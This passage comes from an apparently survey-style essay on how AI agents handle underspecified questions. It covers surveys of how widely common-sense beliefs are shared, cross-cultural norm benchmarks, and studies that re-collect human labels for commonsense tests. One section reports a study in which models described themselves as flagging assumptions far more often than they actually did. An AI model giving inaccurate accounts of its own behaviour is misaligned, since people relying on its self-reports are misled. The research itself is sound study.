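In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) sorted replies into almost exactly the three behaviours described above. They studied research agents, which search the web and write long reports. They first found that when junior researchers reworded a question after a disappointing report, the original wording had usually lacked a scope, a technical term or a preference about the answer. They then removed these details from the questions in three existing tests. The table gives the range across the tests for questions with all of these details removed.

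| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| DR Tulu | 1% or less | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 2% or less | 6–18% | 80–93% |

In one example, the mention of surgery was removed from a question about a drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery. DR Tulu then wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its answer's score against the original question halved. Across the tests, the cited sources supported the claims about as well as before, so an answer can be well sourced and still address a question the user didn't ask.

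In three of four comparisons, reports that stated an assumption lost more marks than reports that left it unstated, but this doesn't mean that stating assumptions is harmful. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents tend to notice a gap when it is large, and a large gap lowers the score whatever the agent does next. Their scoring also leaves out the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that readers can see at once when a report is about the wrong thing.

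Results are more varied for everyday requests. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 86 ordinary tasks, with another model playing the user. Most GPT and Claude models tended to state their assumptions, except for some of the smaller ones. Qwen's and Google's models more often made assumptions without saying so, for example by planning a trip as if the traveller had a car. Some replies needed no assumption. When a parent wanted to limit a child's tablet use, Claude asked which device it was, while GPT gave instructions for several. A chatbot could likewise answer the birthday question by describing both Ruth's custom and Owen's and letting the guest choose.

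A model's description of its own behaviour is a poor guide to what it does. Song and colleagues gave 14 of the models a multiple-choice question about how they typically handle missing information. The models chose "proceeds with flagged assumptions" in 62.1% of the answers, but they did this in only 35.5% of the tasks where the issue arose. It can also be hard to change how a model handles missing information by instructing it. When the researchers told Gemma 4 12B to use the approach it used least, its rate of using that approach stayed at 1.6%. The rate for the larger Gemma 4 31B rose from 1.6% to 11.6%.

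### When a question is worth the user's time

Someone who asks about a party may not want an interview first. Suppose that a default answer suits a share $p$ of the people who send a certain request, that a wrong answer costs a user $W$, and that replying to a question costs $Q$. If the reply always led to the right answer, asking would be worthwhile on average when

$$(1-p)\,W > Q.$$

If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as asking a question, the chatbot should ask when its default suits 80% of users, but not when it suits 95%. A large majority and low stakes can therefore justify a default that one user in twenty would reject, so using it doesn't require assuming that everyone agrees. Stating the assumption is less disruptive than asking a question and still lets users who disagree object. Shaikh and colleagues (2023) accept that assuming is often fine in casual chat, but not when a person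 seeking support may be at risk of suicide.

The formula overstates the value of questions, because many of them don't lead to the right answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026), on software tasks, gives the example of asking an ordinary user about the internal state of a cache manager, which few could describe. In *ClarEval* (2026), a coding model told to "organize" a list asked about side issues and took three turns to ask the question that mattered, how to sort it. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), Claude's habit of asking one question worked better on long office tasks than GPT-5.2's repeated questions, though the models also differ in other ways. Telling a model to ask more can make it ask too often. With such an instruction, GPT-3.5 put follow-up questions in 42% of its emotional-support messages, compared with 28% for the human supporters, and hardly got better at choosing when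 to ask them.

Well-chosen questions seem to bother people less than this argument suggests. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for decisions such as choosing earbuds or a flat. Half of them first answered two multiple-choice questions about their preferences. Only 17% of this group agreed that the questions were an extra effort, and the group was more satisfied and felt better understood than the others. But people who had answered questions also checked the recommendations less, spending 55 seconds reading each one, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted 52% of the recommendations that broke one of their stated requirements, compared with 39% for the others. They were especially likely to miss an error in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about. So if an assistant asks Owen about his friends' customs, he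 may be more likely to accept its next answer, whether or not it is right.

Some researchers now train models to choose their questions. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) measures a question's value by the improvement its answer brings. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes a similar measure. After a simulated user replies to a question, a second, fixed model predicts the correct final answer twice, once with the reply and once without it. The more the reply improves the prediction, the larger the reward for asking. A separate reward depends on whether the original request was ambiguous.

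This method needs a correct answer for every training example. That makes sense when the user has something definite in mind but hasn't said it. It suits the birthday question less well, because the guest is asking in order to find out the answer. A developer could set a different target for each kind of user, "yes" for people who share Ruth's beliefs and "no" for those who share Owen's, but would first have to find out what those beliefs are and how they vary.

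### Silence and what a model represents

A model that silently applies Ruth's rule may not be assuming that everyone accepts it, since models can recognise an ambiguity without asking about it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 factual questions to answer. Of these, 575 were ambiguous, such as who played Annie, a part that different actresses took in different films. No model asked for clarification in more than about 5% of its replies to the ambiguous questions. When asked instead to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models correctly identified between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous ones.

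The gap between the two tasks is probably smaller than it looks. The first task told the models to answer, which discourages clarifying questions. In the second, many models also labelled clear questions as ambiguous, and a model that often does this will catch most of the truly ambiguous ones even if it is poor at telling the two kinds apart. Still, the result shows that a direct answer doesn't prove that a model missed the alternatives.

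A model could give the same "yes, bring a present" reply if it represented the rule as universal, if it represented it as the majority view, or if it represented nothing about who holds it and had learned that answers without questions earn higher marks. An openly stated assumption is no more conclusive, because it can be a habit of phrasing. In ARGOS we can identify the step at which a rule becomes a fixed premise for everyone. With a chat model, we can only hypothesize that the reply comes from assuming everyone agrees, and counting the model's questions can't confirm this. A more direct test would have the model estimate how many people accept Ruth's rule, then compare the estimate with people's own answers.

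## Surveys of how widely everyday beliefs are shared

To check a model's estimate of how many people accept Ruth's rule, we need to know how many people actually do. In *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*, Whiting and Watts (2024) observe that people appeal to common sense in conversation, in politics and when they evaluate AI, but that nobody had measured what makes a claim commonsensical or how widely people share such claims.

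The usual definition of common sense, "what all sensible people know", doesn't help measure how widely a belief is shared. *How "Common" is Common Sense?*, a page by Whiting and Watts's research group, CSSLab, points out that the definition is circular, because we recognise sensible people by their common sense. Whiting and Watts avoid this problem by counting every respondent's answer equally, without first deciding who is sensible.

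### Two questions about 4,407 claims

Whiting and Watts collected 4,407 short English claims from seven sources. Someone had judged each claim to be self-evident, or at least plausible enough to persuade other people. The examples below come from Nguyen and colleagues, who later used the same claims to score 35 language models.

| Source | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Participants asked for claims about a given subject | 832 | "5 is a lot bigger than 1." |
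| Aphorisms from books | 709 | "A doctor and a farmer know more than a doctor alone." |
| ATOMIC, a database of everyday situations | 697 | "If max attracts sam's attention then sam feels curious about max." |
| US political campaign emails | 668 | "Access to healthcare should be available for all without worry of debt." |
| Participants asked to complete a sentence | 630 | "If alex sees a bat he will poke the bat." |
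| ConceptNet | 581 | "A ball is round." |
| News media | 290 | "A low covid positivity rate should allow for restrictions to be loosened." |

In September 2022, Whiting and Watts recruited 2,141 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. All but ten were from the United States. The final sample was the 2,046 who took two short psychological tests and said they had answered honestly. Each person rated 50 randomly chosen claims, which gave 102,300 ratings, or about 23 for each claim.

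For each claim, people answered two yes-or-no questions: whether they agreed with it, and whether they thought most other people would. The second question matters because people rely on common sense when they deal with each other. If every guest at a birthday party thought presents were required but believed that nobody else did, they would all agree, but none of them could take the rule for granted when talking to the others.

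### How to score a claim

Let $p$ be the share of raters who agree with a claim. The claim's consensus score measures how far the raters are from an even split:

$$c = 2\,\lvert p - 0.5\rvert.$$

It is 0 if exactly half of them agree, and 1 if they all agree or all disagree. A claim that everyone rejects therefore has as much consensus as one that everyone accepts. The awareness score, $a$, is the share of raters who correctly predict which side the majority is on. Commonsensicality combines the two by taking the square root of their product:

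$$m = \sqrt{c \times a}.$$

Take the claim "Experience is imperative to run a country". Of the 22 people who rated it, 19 agreed (86%), and 21 thought that most others would agree (95%). So

$$c = 2\,\left\lvert \tfrac{19}{22} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right\rvert = 0.73, \qquad a = \tfrac{21}{22} = 0.95, \qquad m = \sqrt{0.73 \times 0.95} = 0.83.$$

The formula multiplies consensus by awareness, so a claim scores high on commonsensicality only if both are high. The guests all privately favour presents, so consensus is 1, but awareness is 0, which makes commonsensicality 0.

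Consensus is a stricter measure than percentage agreement. If sixty of a hundred guests accept Ruth's rule, its consensus is only 0.2. Even if all hundred know that most accept it, its commonsensicality is 0.45. Only 12 of 21 people agreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up", so that claim's commonsensicality could not have exceeded 0.38, however well people predicted each other's answers.

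The median claim scored 0.70. That score would mean that about 75% of raters were on the same side if everyone had correctly predicted the majority view, or about 81% if a fifth of them had predicted wrongly. So for a typical claim, one in every four or five raters disagreed with the majority.

Awareness was generally higher than consensus, partly because the two are scaled differently. If 86% of people agree with a claim and 86% predict the majority correctly, awareness is 0.86 and consensus is 0.72. A better test of how well people know each other's beliefs is to compare the share who agree with a claim to the share people expect to agree. CSSLab reports that the two shares were almost equal on average for technical subjects, but that people overestimated how many others agreed with claims about religion.

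How many claims count as common sense depends on the cut-off. According to *Common sense is not actually very common*, a press summary of the study, about 44% of the claims passed at 75%, but only 6.6% passed when everyone had to agree. The summary describes the 75% as a share of respondents, whereas Liu (2024), in *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, a set of slides explaining the paper, applies the cut-off to the commonsensicality score. The median score of 0.70 fits Liu's description, since slightly fewer than half of the claims would then be expected to score above 0.75.

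Each claim received about 23 ratings, so individual scores are rough. If 19 out of 22 people agree with a claim, the share of the wider population that agrees could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 95%. Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly split the raters into two random halves and scored the claims separately in each. The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.60, where 1 would be a perfect match. Small samples also make consensus look a little higher than it is. If a population is evenly split, a sample of 23 people will lean one way by chance, and the average consensus score will be about 0.17 instead of 0. Even if all 23 people agree, some of the population may not. If 95% of a population accepts a claim, there is a 31% chance that 23 people picked at random will all accept it.

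### Which claims people share

Plainly worded claims about physical facts scored highest, and abstract claims about people and society scored lowest. The press summary's high-scoring examples are "triangles have three sides" and the advice to avoid close contact with people who are ill. Its low-scoring examples are that perception is the only source of knowledge and that "all human beings are created equal". Some people may have rejected the last claim because people are born with different talents, while others accepted it because everyone has the same rights, even if both groups agreed on both points.

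Liu reports that claims about technology, natural science and geography scored higher than claims about philosophy, social science and religion. Claims that participants supplied on request also scored higher than claims from news articles, campaign emails and aphorisms. This makes sense, because people seldom argue for something that nobody doubts, and a campaign that appeals to common sense is often trying to persuade voters who disagree.

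Other participants had classified each claim as a fact or an opinion. Nguyen and colleagues found that the 1,602 facts scored 9.4 percentage points higher on average than the 2,805 opinions. Including only the facts would have raised the overall average by only six points, so the large number of opinions is not the main reason why scores were so far below 100%.

Ruth's rule is a norm about social life, and many people would call it an opinion, so the survey gives some reason to expect less agreement about it than about hot sauce being spicy. But the survey's results are averages over hundreds of claims, and we can't infer from them how many people accept this rule.

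### Which people share them

Whiting and Watts also scored each person on consensus, the share of their 50 claims on which they sided with the majority, and awareness, the share on which they correctly predicted the majority view. A person's commonsensicality score is again the square root of the product of the two. The median commonsensicality score was 79%, and most people's consensus and awareness scores were close together, so a typical person sided with the majority on about 40 of the 50 claims.

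Whiting and Watts found that people who did well on the two psychological tests tended to have higher commonsensicality scores. One test measures social perceptiveness by asking people to infer emotions from photographs of eyes, and the other uses short puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. These tests predicted the scores better than anything else in the study, while age, gender, education, income and politics made little difference. Attention may explain part of the correlation, since people who answer carelessly will do badly on the puzzles and also disagree with the majority more often.

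A person's background could still strongly influence what they believe, because people can have the same consensus score while disagreeing with the majority about different claims. For example, a Democrat who disagrees with the majority on ten of fifty claims, all about border control, has the same score as a Republican who disagrees on ten of the same fifty, all about healthcare. To learn whether people with similar backgrounds share similar beliefs, we would have to compare their answers claim by claim.

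### How many beliefs a group has in common

Even when most people agree about each claim separately, few of them may agree about all the claims together. Suppose that four friends answer these four questions:

| | Are rabbits animals? | Should guests bring a present unless told not to? | Is catfish seafood? | Should one shelter from rain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Owen | yes | **no** | yes | yes |
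| Mina | yes | yes | **no** | yes |
| Tom | yes | yes | yes | **no** |

At least three of the four people agree on each question, and all four agree about rabbits. But at most three give the same answers to any two questions, at most two give the same answers to any three, and no two people agree on all four questions.

Whiting and Watts measure this with *pq* common sense. For given values of $p$ and $q$, a population has it if a group containing at least a fraction $p$ of the people gives the same answers to at least a fraction $q$ of the claims. The value of $p$ is the size of that group, not the share of people who agree with one claim. Among the four friends, the largest possible $p$ is 100% when $q$ is 25%, and it falls to 75%, 50% and 25% as $q$ rises to 50%, 75% and 100%.

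Filling in the real table would have taken about nine million answers, one for each person and claim, but Whiting and Watts had only about 1% of them. According to CSSLab, they trained a statistical model on those answers to predict the rest from people's characteristics and the type of claim. They then used a standard algorithm to search for groups of people who agreed on every claim in some set. For the published curve, they used 50 claims that ranged from low to high commonsensicality.

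According to Liu's account of that curve, the largest group that shared a quarter of the 50 claims contained about 8% of the people. For half of the claims, the figure was close to 0%. Whiting and Watts think even these numbers are probably too high, since their model tended to predict more agreement than there was.

The 8% seems startlingly low, but it doesn't require much disagreement about any single claim. A quarter of 50 claims is about 13. If 82% of people accepted each of the 13, and accepting one made a person no more likely to accept another, then the share who accepted them all would be

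$$0.82^{13} \approx 0.08.$$

For 25 claims, the same calculation gives less than 1%. Small disagreements add up quickly, as in the table of four friends. Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the university's business school, describes the study as finding that larger groups have fewer beliefs in common. This is true by definition, since adding a person to a group can never increase the number of claims on which everyone agrees. The survey adds an estimate of how quickly that number falls as groups grow.

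The fall hardly matters for a single question. The birthday question depends on only one or two beliefs, so Ruth can answer it for Mina without knowing Mina's views on unrelated things. But a chatbot may answer hundreds of questions for the same person. If it always assumed what the majority believes, and if those assumptions were like the claims in this survey, a typical user would reject about one in five of them. Nearly every user could then, at some point, get an answer based on a belief they don't share, even if most people held each belief the chatbot assumed.

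### What a yes or no leaves out

Some of the disagreement measured in this survey comes from loose wording. For example, one of the ConceptNet claims is that people who surf the web start by turning on their computer. Somebody might reject this because they use a phone, because their computer is always on, or because they don't count turning it on as part of surfing. All these people could have the same beliefs about computers as someone who answers yes.

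Respondents also could not answer "it depends" or "I don't know". The claim "A cat doesn't want to get wet" is true of most cats but not all, and a forced answer doesn't show whether a person was thinking of most cats or all cats. Respondents who had never heard of "Lizzie fletcher" still had to agree or disagree with a campaign claim that she will be an effective leader. Someone may agree with an aphorism only because they like the phrase. Whiting and Watts asked for a reason for each answer, but respondents had to choose it from a fixed list.

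These problems mostly make common sense look less common than it is, but the sample may have the opposite effect because it leaves out many people who might disagree. About 80% of the respondents were white, 62% had at least a four-year college degree, and Democrats outnumbered Republicans by almost two to one. All of them had chosen to do paid tasks online. The researchers have since opened a version of the survey to anyone with internet access, and Gardiner, who writes for CSSLab, reported in 2024 that it had over 100,000 visitors in a week. This can make the sample larger, but it still isn't random, because the visitors are people who want to test their common sense.

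### Everyday knowledge in many countries

Almost all of these answers came from one country. *BLEnD* (2024), a test by Myung and colleagues, covers everyday life in 16 countries and regions and 13 languages. It includes places that share a language but have very different cultures, such as North and South Korea. Myung and colleagues point out that this kind of everyday knowledge is often missing from the online sources that models learn from, such as Wikipedia.

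Native speakers wrote the questions, which cover food, sports, family, education, holidays and leisure, and work. The collection contains about 52,600 question-answer pairs, according to *Simorgh at SemEval-2026 task 7* (2026), an entry in a competition that used it. In one part of the competition, systems wrote short answers in the language of the question. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions in English. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026), another entry, explains that each of the four options represents the cultural perspective of a different country. For example, a question might ask what schoolchildren usually eat for breakfast in Greece and offer the usual breakfasts in Greece, Mexico, Iran and South Korea as options. Only the Greek breakfast would count as correct, even though the others are ordinary in their own countries.

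The table gives multiple-choice scores from *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026), the organisers' report on the competition. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 are general-purpose models, and GUIR is one of the entries.

| Country or region | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3 | GUIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 97% | 96% | 99% |
| Spain | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| United States | 95% | 93% | 99% |
| Greece | 92% | 94% | 98% |
| Assam (India) | 83% | 74% | 100% |
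| Azerbaijan | 80% | 81% | 99% |

The two general-purpose models did clearly worse on Assam and Azerbaijan than on Britain or Spain. GUIR had almost no gap between these places, which suggests that a system built for the task can close much of the gap. It scored lower on North Korea, though, at about 92%, compared with 99% on South Korea. The questions come from the first version of *BLEnD*, from 2024, so some systems may have been trained on them.

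A model can score well on these questions without knowing much about what people in a country do. It can pick the right option by recognising which breakfast sounds Greek, even if it can't estimate how many Greek children eat it. The format also allows only one correct answer per country, so it can detect when a model assumes that the whole world eats the same breakfast, but not when it assumes that every family in Greece does.

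### Norms in 90 societies

The Global Study of Everyday Norms, published in 2025, measures degrees of approval. More than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate it is to do each of 15 things, such as talking, kissing, flirting or reading a newspaper, in each of 10 situations. Each society has an average rating for each of the 150 scenarios, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. For example, laughing is appropriate at a party but inappropriate at a funeral, and societies can differ over how inappropriate it is.

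Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, compared these ratings with estimates from four models. They named a society in the prompt and asked the model to predict the average rating people there would give. They then measured how much the estimates varied between societies and how accurately they reflected which societies were stricter or more permissive.

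| Model | Variation between societies, as a share of the real variation | Correlation with the real pattern | Average error, in scale points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 | 0.85 |

All four models made societies look too similar, with less than half of the real variation. Ignorance would have this effect even if the models did not treat norms as universal, because a sensible forecaster who knows little about a society will guess something close to the world average. If the guesses correlate with the truth at only 0.27, the squared errors are smallest when the guesses vary about 27% as much as the truth does. By that standard, the models' estimates varied too much for how little the models knew, so the low correlations are the more serious problem. Eriksson and colleagues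 leave open whether the models lack the knowledge or the prompts failed to bring it out.

The models distinguished between societies fairly well on kissing and flirting, which respondents often called vulgar, but poorly on talking and reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about differences over vulgar behaviour. If so, the models are least accurate on the norms that people rarely write about, which are also the ones people are most likely to leave unstated in a question.

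Changing the language of the prompt helped only a little. When the researchers repeated part of the test in the languages of the original survey, the correlations rose by 0.04 to 0.12. Algeria and Saudi Arabia are a useful comparison because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models reproduced the difference between the two countries, in English or in Arabic.

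The researchers also ran the test without naming a society, which is closer to how people ordinarily use a chatbot. In three of the four models, the ratings were closest to the model's own estimates for the United States, and in the fourth the United States came second. But the ratings were not especially close to Americans' actual survey answers. The United States ranked between 4th and 24th of the 90 societies, depending on the model, for how closely its survey answers matched the ratings. So a person who doesn't say where they live may get an answer based on a model's estimate of American norms, which might not match Americans' own views.

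Newer models have replaced these four and may do better. Most of the survey's respondents were students, although in the societies with enough students to check, their averages were almost identical to those of the full sample. An average hides differences within a society. If half of a country strongly approves of something and half strongly disapproves, it gets the same rating as a country where everyone is indifferent. A model could match all 90 averages and still wrongly treat Ruth and Owen, who grew up in the same house, as having the same norms.

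### Beliefs too obvious to survey

Someone who thinks that common sense really is common could object that all these surveys leave out most of what everyone already knows, because people seldom say it or write it down. Lenat's example of common sense was that an object can't be in two places at once. Campaign emails don't mention this, and asking about it in a questionnaire would probably annoy respondents. The same goes for the beliefs that a cup stays on the table when we look away, that water runs downhill, and that someone who died last year won't attend a party this year. There may be an enormous number of such beliefs that hardly anyone disputes.

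The objection undermines any figure for how much of common sense people share, because there is no natural list of all a person's beliefs and so no correct percentage. Whiting and Watts found that 6.6% of the 4,407 claims they happened to collect met the strictest standard. They could have raised that percentage as far as they liked by adding claims such as "a horse is bigger than a mouse" and "a horse is bigger than a wasp", or lowered it by adding aphorisms.

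Careless answers also make obvious claims look less widely shared. Suppose everyone accepts a claim and knows that everyone else does, but each answer has a 2% chance of being a mistake. If 23 people each answered two questions, the claim would get a perfect score only about 40% of the time.

Wide agreement may also extend beyond the physical world. *Across Cultures, People Share Beliefs on How Children’s Minds Grow* (Association for Psychological Science, 2026) reports that people from around the world hold similar beliefs about mental development. Even on norms, societies that differ greatly can still agree on a good deal. For example, two societies can both think that laughing at a funeral is wrong and differ only over how wrong it is.

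The objection is probably right about most of what a person believes, but it is much less help to a program that has to answer a question, because the program needs the premises that settle that question, and in the birthday case not everyone shares those premises. To find out how often the assumption of universal agreement leads to a wrong answer, researchers would have to start from questions that people actually ask, identify the premises that settle them, and survey people about those premises. Whiting and Watts's results show that many claims somebody presented as common sense are rejected by a sizeable minority, but the claims were not sampled in this way.

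## Tests of common sense answered again by new people

AI researchers grade models with large collections of everyday questions. Most of these tests give each question a single reference label and count any other answer as wrong. Several research groups have put the same questions to new people and compared their answers with the labels. This gives a more direct measure of how often people disagree about answers than a survey of claims does, although the questions come from test designers who didn't need the answers.

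### How a question gets its label

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024), in *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, describe how two widely used tests got their labels. For Social IQa, which is about social situations, five people answered each question and the majority answer became the label. For CommonsenseQA, people wrote questions from the links between concepts in ConceptNet, and a second person approved each answer. In a newer test, *LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA* (2026), annotators judge both whether they accept an answer and whether most adults would, much as respondents did in Whiting and Watts's survey. But only two people check each answer, and an adjudicator settles any dispute, so each answer still gets a single label.

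Suppose a test included the birthday question, and 60% of people shared Ruth's rule. If five people were picked at random, most of them would say yes about 68% of the time and no the rest of the time, so the label would depend partly on who was picked. With either label, anyone who disagreed would be marked wrong.

The scoring treats Owen's answer exactly like a slip, even if the designer meant the label only as an estimate of what most people think. That makes sense only if every reasonable person would agree with Ruth. Nguyen and colleagues object to single labels for this reason, and the tests that Cotnareanu and colleagues used for their 2026 solver also have single labels. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, point out that people score 90% or less on Social IQa. They doubt that people are wrong on the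 remaining questions, since the labels also came from people.

### Nine tests answered with sliders

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, took 30 random questions from each of nine tests and collected 2,685 responses from 117 people recruited online. People used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how far they agreed with an answer, rather than picking one, and then a second slider to rate their confidence. If a question had several answers with a slider each, the researchers counted the highest-rated answer as the person's choice. For yes-or-no questions, they checked which side of 50 the slider was on.

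| Test | Responses per question | Responses that matched the label |
|---|---|---|
| Simple ethical questions | 10 | 88% |
| BigToM (what characters believe and do) | 9 or 10 | 82% |
| Irony identification | 9 | 73% |
| Fantasy reasoning | 7 | 73% |
| Dark humor detection | 22 | 73% |
| Moral permissibility | 11 | 72% |
| Social IQa | 6 | 68% |
| Ambiguous stories | 4 | 53% |
| Social support | 11 | 45% |

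The average across the nine tests was 69.7%, but this doesn't mean that 30% of the labels were wrong. If 70 out of 100 people gave the labelled answer to each question, the average person would match 70% of the labels, even though the majority's answer would match every label. Ying and colleagues chose these tests because they cover subjective matters like morality and humour, so agreement is probably higher on questions such as what happens to a dropped glass. They describe the social-support score as below chance, which they put at 50%, but that test has three possible answers, so guessing would give about 33%.

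One of the social-support questions asks how supportive this statement is: "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." The label is "unsupportive". On a scale where 100 means definitely supportive, people rated the statement 69.4 on average, and most ratings were between 50 and 100. A rating had to be 33 or lower to match the label.

The label could still have been right in the original setting. The statement comes from a collection of messages in online communities, and people saw it without the surrounding conversation. It would support a writer whose work somebody had criticised, but it would contradict the critic. Two people who imagine different conversations can therefore give opposite ratings even if they agree on what counts as support.

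In other cases, the question format creates the disagreement. One Social IQa question is about why Jan, who was scared that there might be a robber, searched the house. The options are "be safe", "was afraid of criminals" and "secure", and the second is labelled correct. Most people rated all three as highly likely. If they had been forced to choose one, they might have chosen different options without disagreeing about Jan.

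### How often five people agree

Kejriwal and colleagues borrowed the idea of a noise audit from *Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein about judgments that vary when they should be identical, such as prison terms for similar crimes. For their larger audit, they used 2,000 short sentences from ComVE, a test that pairs sensible sentences ("He drinks milk") with odd ones ("He drinks apple"). They showed the sentences one at a time to 244 online workers and had five workers judge whether each sentence was plausible. All five agreed on 1,249 sentences (62%), one dissented on 497 (25%), and two dissented on 254 (13%).

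We can check whether carelessness alone would produce these numbers. Suppose that everyone really agrees about every sentence, but that each judgment has the same chance of being a slip. For all five workers to agree on 62% of the sentences, the slip rate would have to be about 9%, since

$$0.91^5 \approx 0.62.$$

At that rate, slips alone would split the workers three to two on about 134 sentences, but they split that way on 254, so something about particular sentences must have divided people. For example, some workers rejected "a dog plays volleyball", while others accepted it, perhaps because they had seen a dog hit a ball over a net. Showing each sentence on its own probably added to the disagreement, because ComVE's designers meant people to choose the more plausible of two sentences.

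In the smaller audit, six annotators (three doctoral students and three researchers on the study) answered 2,379 prompts about travel, camping, bad weather and dental cleaning. An annotator's answers typically matched the most common answer among the other five more than 85% of the time. Some of the differences came from how people used the rating scale. On the bad-weather prompts, the share of positive answers varied between annotators with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points on a four-point scale, but only 5 when the choices were true or false.

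Kejriwal and colleagues also tested ChatGPT on 100 ComVE sentences from each level of agreement. It matched the workers' majority answer on 95% of the sentences where all five workers had agreed, 90% where one had dissented and 70% where two had. Against the labels released with the test, its scores were 95%, 86% and 76%. Weighted by the number of sentences at each level, these scores average about 90% with either set of labels, but the 13% of sentences that split people three to two account for 30% to 40% of ChatGPT's errors.

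### Rating each answer on its own

Palta and colleagues took 125 questions from each of two tests, Social IQa and CommonsenseQA. Five people rated each possible answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), for a total of 5,000 ratings, and nobody rated more than one answer to the same question. In each test, the answer with the highest average rating was not the one labelled correct for 28 of the 125 questions (22.4%).

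One of these questions asks how Ash will feel after retaking a failed test and making up for it. "Proud" had the highest average rating, at 4.8, followed by "relieved" at 4.2 and "accomplished" at 3.6, but the label was not "proud". One of the five people who rated "relieved" gave it a 2. If that person had given it a 5, "relieved" would have tied with "proud". With so few ratings for each answer, some of the 28 mismatches in each test are probably due to chance.

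The researchers also showed whole questions to other people and asked them to choose the best answer. The majority's choice matched the label more than 87% of the time. People can find an unlabelled answer more plausible on its own and still choose the labelled one when they compare the options, so the 22.4% figure overstates how many labels a new vote would overturn. All the participants were in the United States, and a more varied group might have disagreed more.

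### Whether one sentence follows from another

In another kind of test, people read two sentences and decide whether the second is true, false or undecided if the first is true. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) describes how people wrote the pairs for SNLI, one of the best-known collections. They read the caption of a photograph and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. MNLI extends the method to other kinds of writing and speech.

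Researchers call the first of these relations "entailment", but they use the word more loosely than logicians do. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) quotes a 2006 definition under which one sentence entails another if a person reading the first would typically infer that the second is most likely true. The definition assumes "common background knowledge", and therefore that readers fill in the same missing premises.

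To find out whether they do, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took 100 pairs from each of five collections and had 50 people rate each pair on a slider. Removing unreliable raters left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. They set aside ten ratings per pair and fitted two statistical models to the rest. One assumed the ratings form a bell curve around a single answer, and the other allowed several clusters. A single cluster was enough for most pairs. But in 20% of the pairs, a second cluster had more than a fifth of the weight, and allowing extra clusters generally gave better predictions of the ratings set aside.

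Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, built ChaosNLI by collecting 100 labels for each of 3,113 sentence pairs from SNLI and MNLI. In one pair, a woman is sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the question is whether she is listening to music. Three of the original five annotators said this was true, but 93 of the new 100 said it was undecided. If only 7% of people think it is true, a majority of five random people will say so about once in 325 times, but with 10,000 pairs there are many chances for this to happen. On another pair, about whether somebody gliding under a huge parachute is "falling to safety", 50 people chose true and 50 chose undecided.

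The new majority differed from the old label in 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. These rates are high because Nie and colleagues chose pairs on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. The changed labels make up about 4% and 5% of the full sets they chose from. They also collected new labels for all 1,532 questions in a test of abduction, in which people choose which of two events better explains how a story got from its beginning to its end. The new majority differed from the original label on 10.6% of these questions.

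### Whether models reproduce the spread of answers

Nie and colleagues measured the distance between the distribution of the 100 labels and the probabilities that models gave to each answer, where 0 means the two distributions are identical and 1 means they have nothing in common. A second group of 100 people came within about 0.07 of the first group on both SNLI and MNLI. The best model's distance was 0.22 on SNLI. On MNLI, all the models were above 0.30, and none did better than a program that gave each answer an equal chance. The models that most often picked the majority answer were not reliably the closest to the spread of human answers.

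Those models are now very old. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison for seven open models that reason before they answer, including versions of Qwen3 and gpt-oss. It treats a model's probabilities for the first token of its answer as a prediction of how people will split. But a model that concludes "undecided" after reasoning may give that answer nearly all the probability, even if it would correctly predict a split when asked about other people. A poor match between the probabilities and people's answers is therefore weak evidence that the model assumes everyone agrees.

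A model could correctly predict that 60% of people would answer "yes" to each of a hundred questions without representing any one person's beliefs. Ying and colleagues argue that a model playing a particular person should be as consistent as that person is, and that the population's spread of answers should come from combining many such people. If Ruth brings a present to a birthday party because it is the custom, she will probably bring one to a wedding too. Counting whole belief profiles would capture this link, which separate random draws for the two events would miss.

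### Telling disagreement from carelessness

One way to find out whether a split reflects real disagreement is to ask the same people again. Suppose that 60% say yes. If everybody were answering at random with a 60% chance of yes, a person asked twice would repeat their answer only 52% of the time, since

$$0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52.$$

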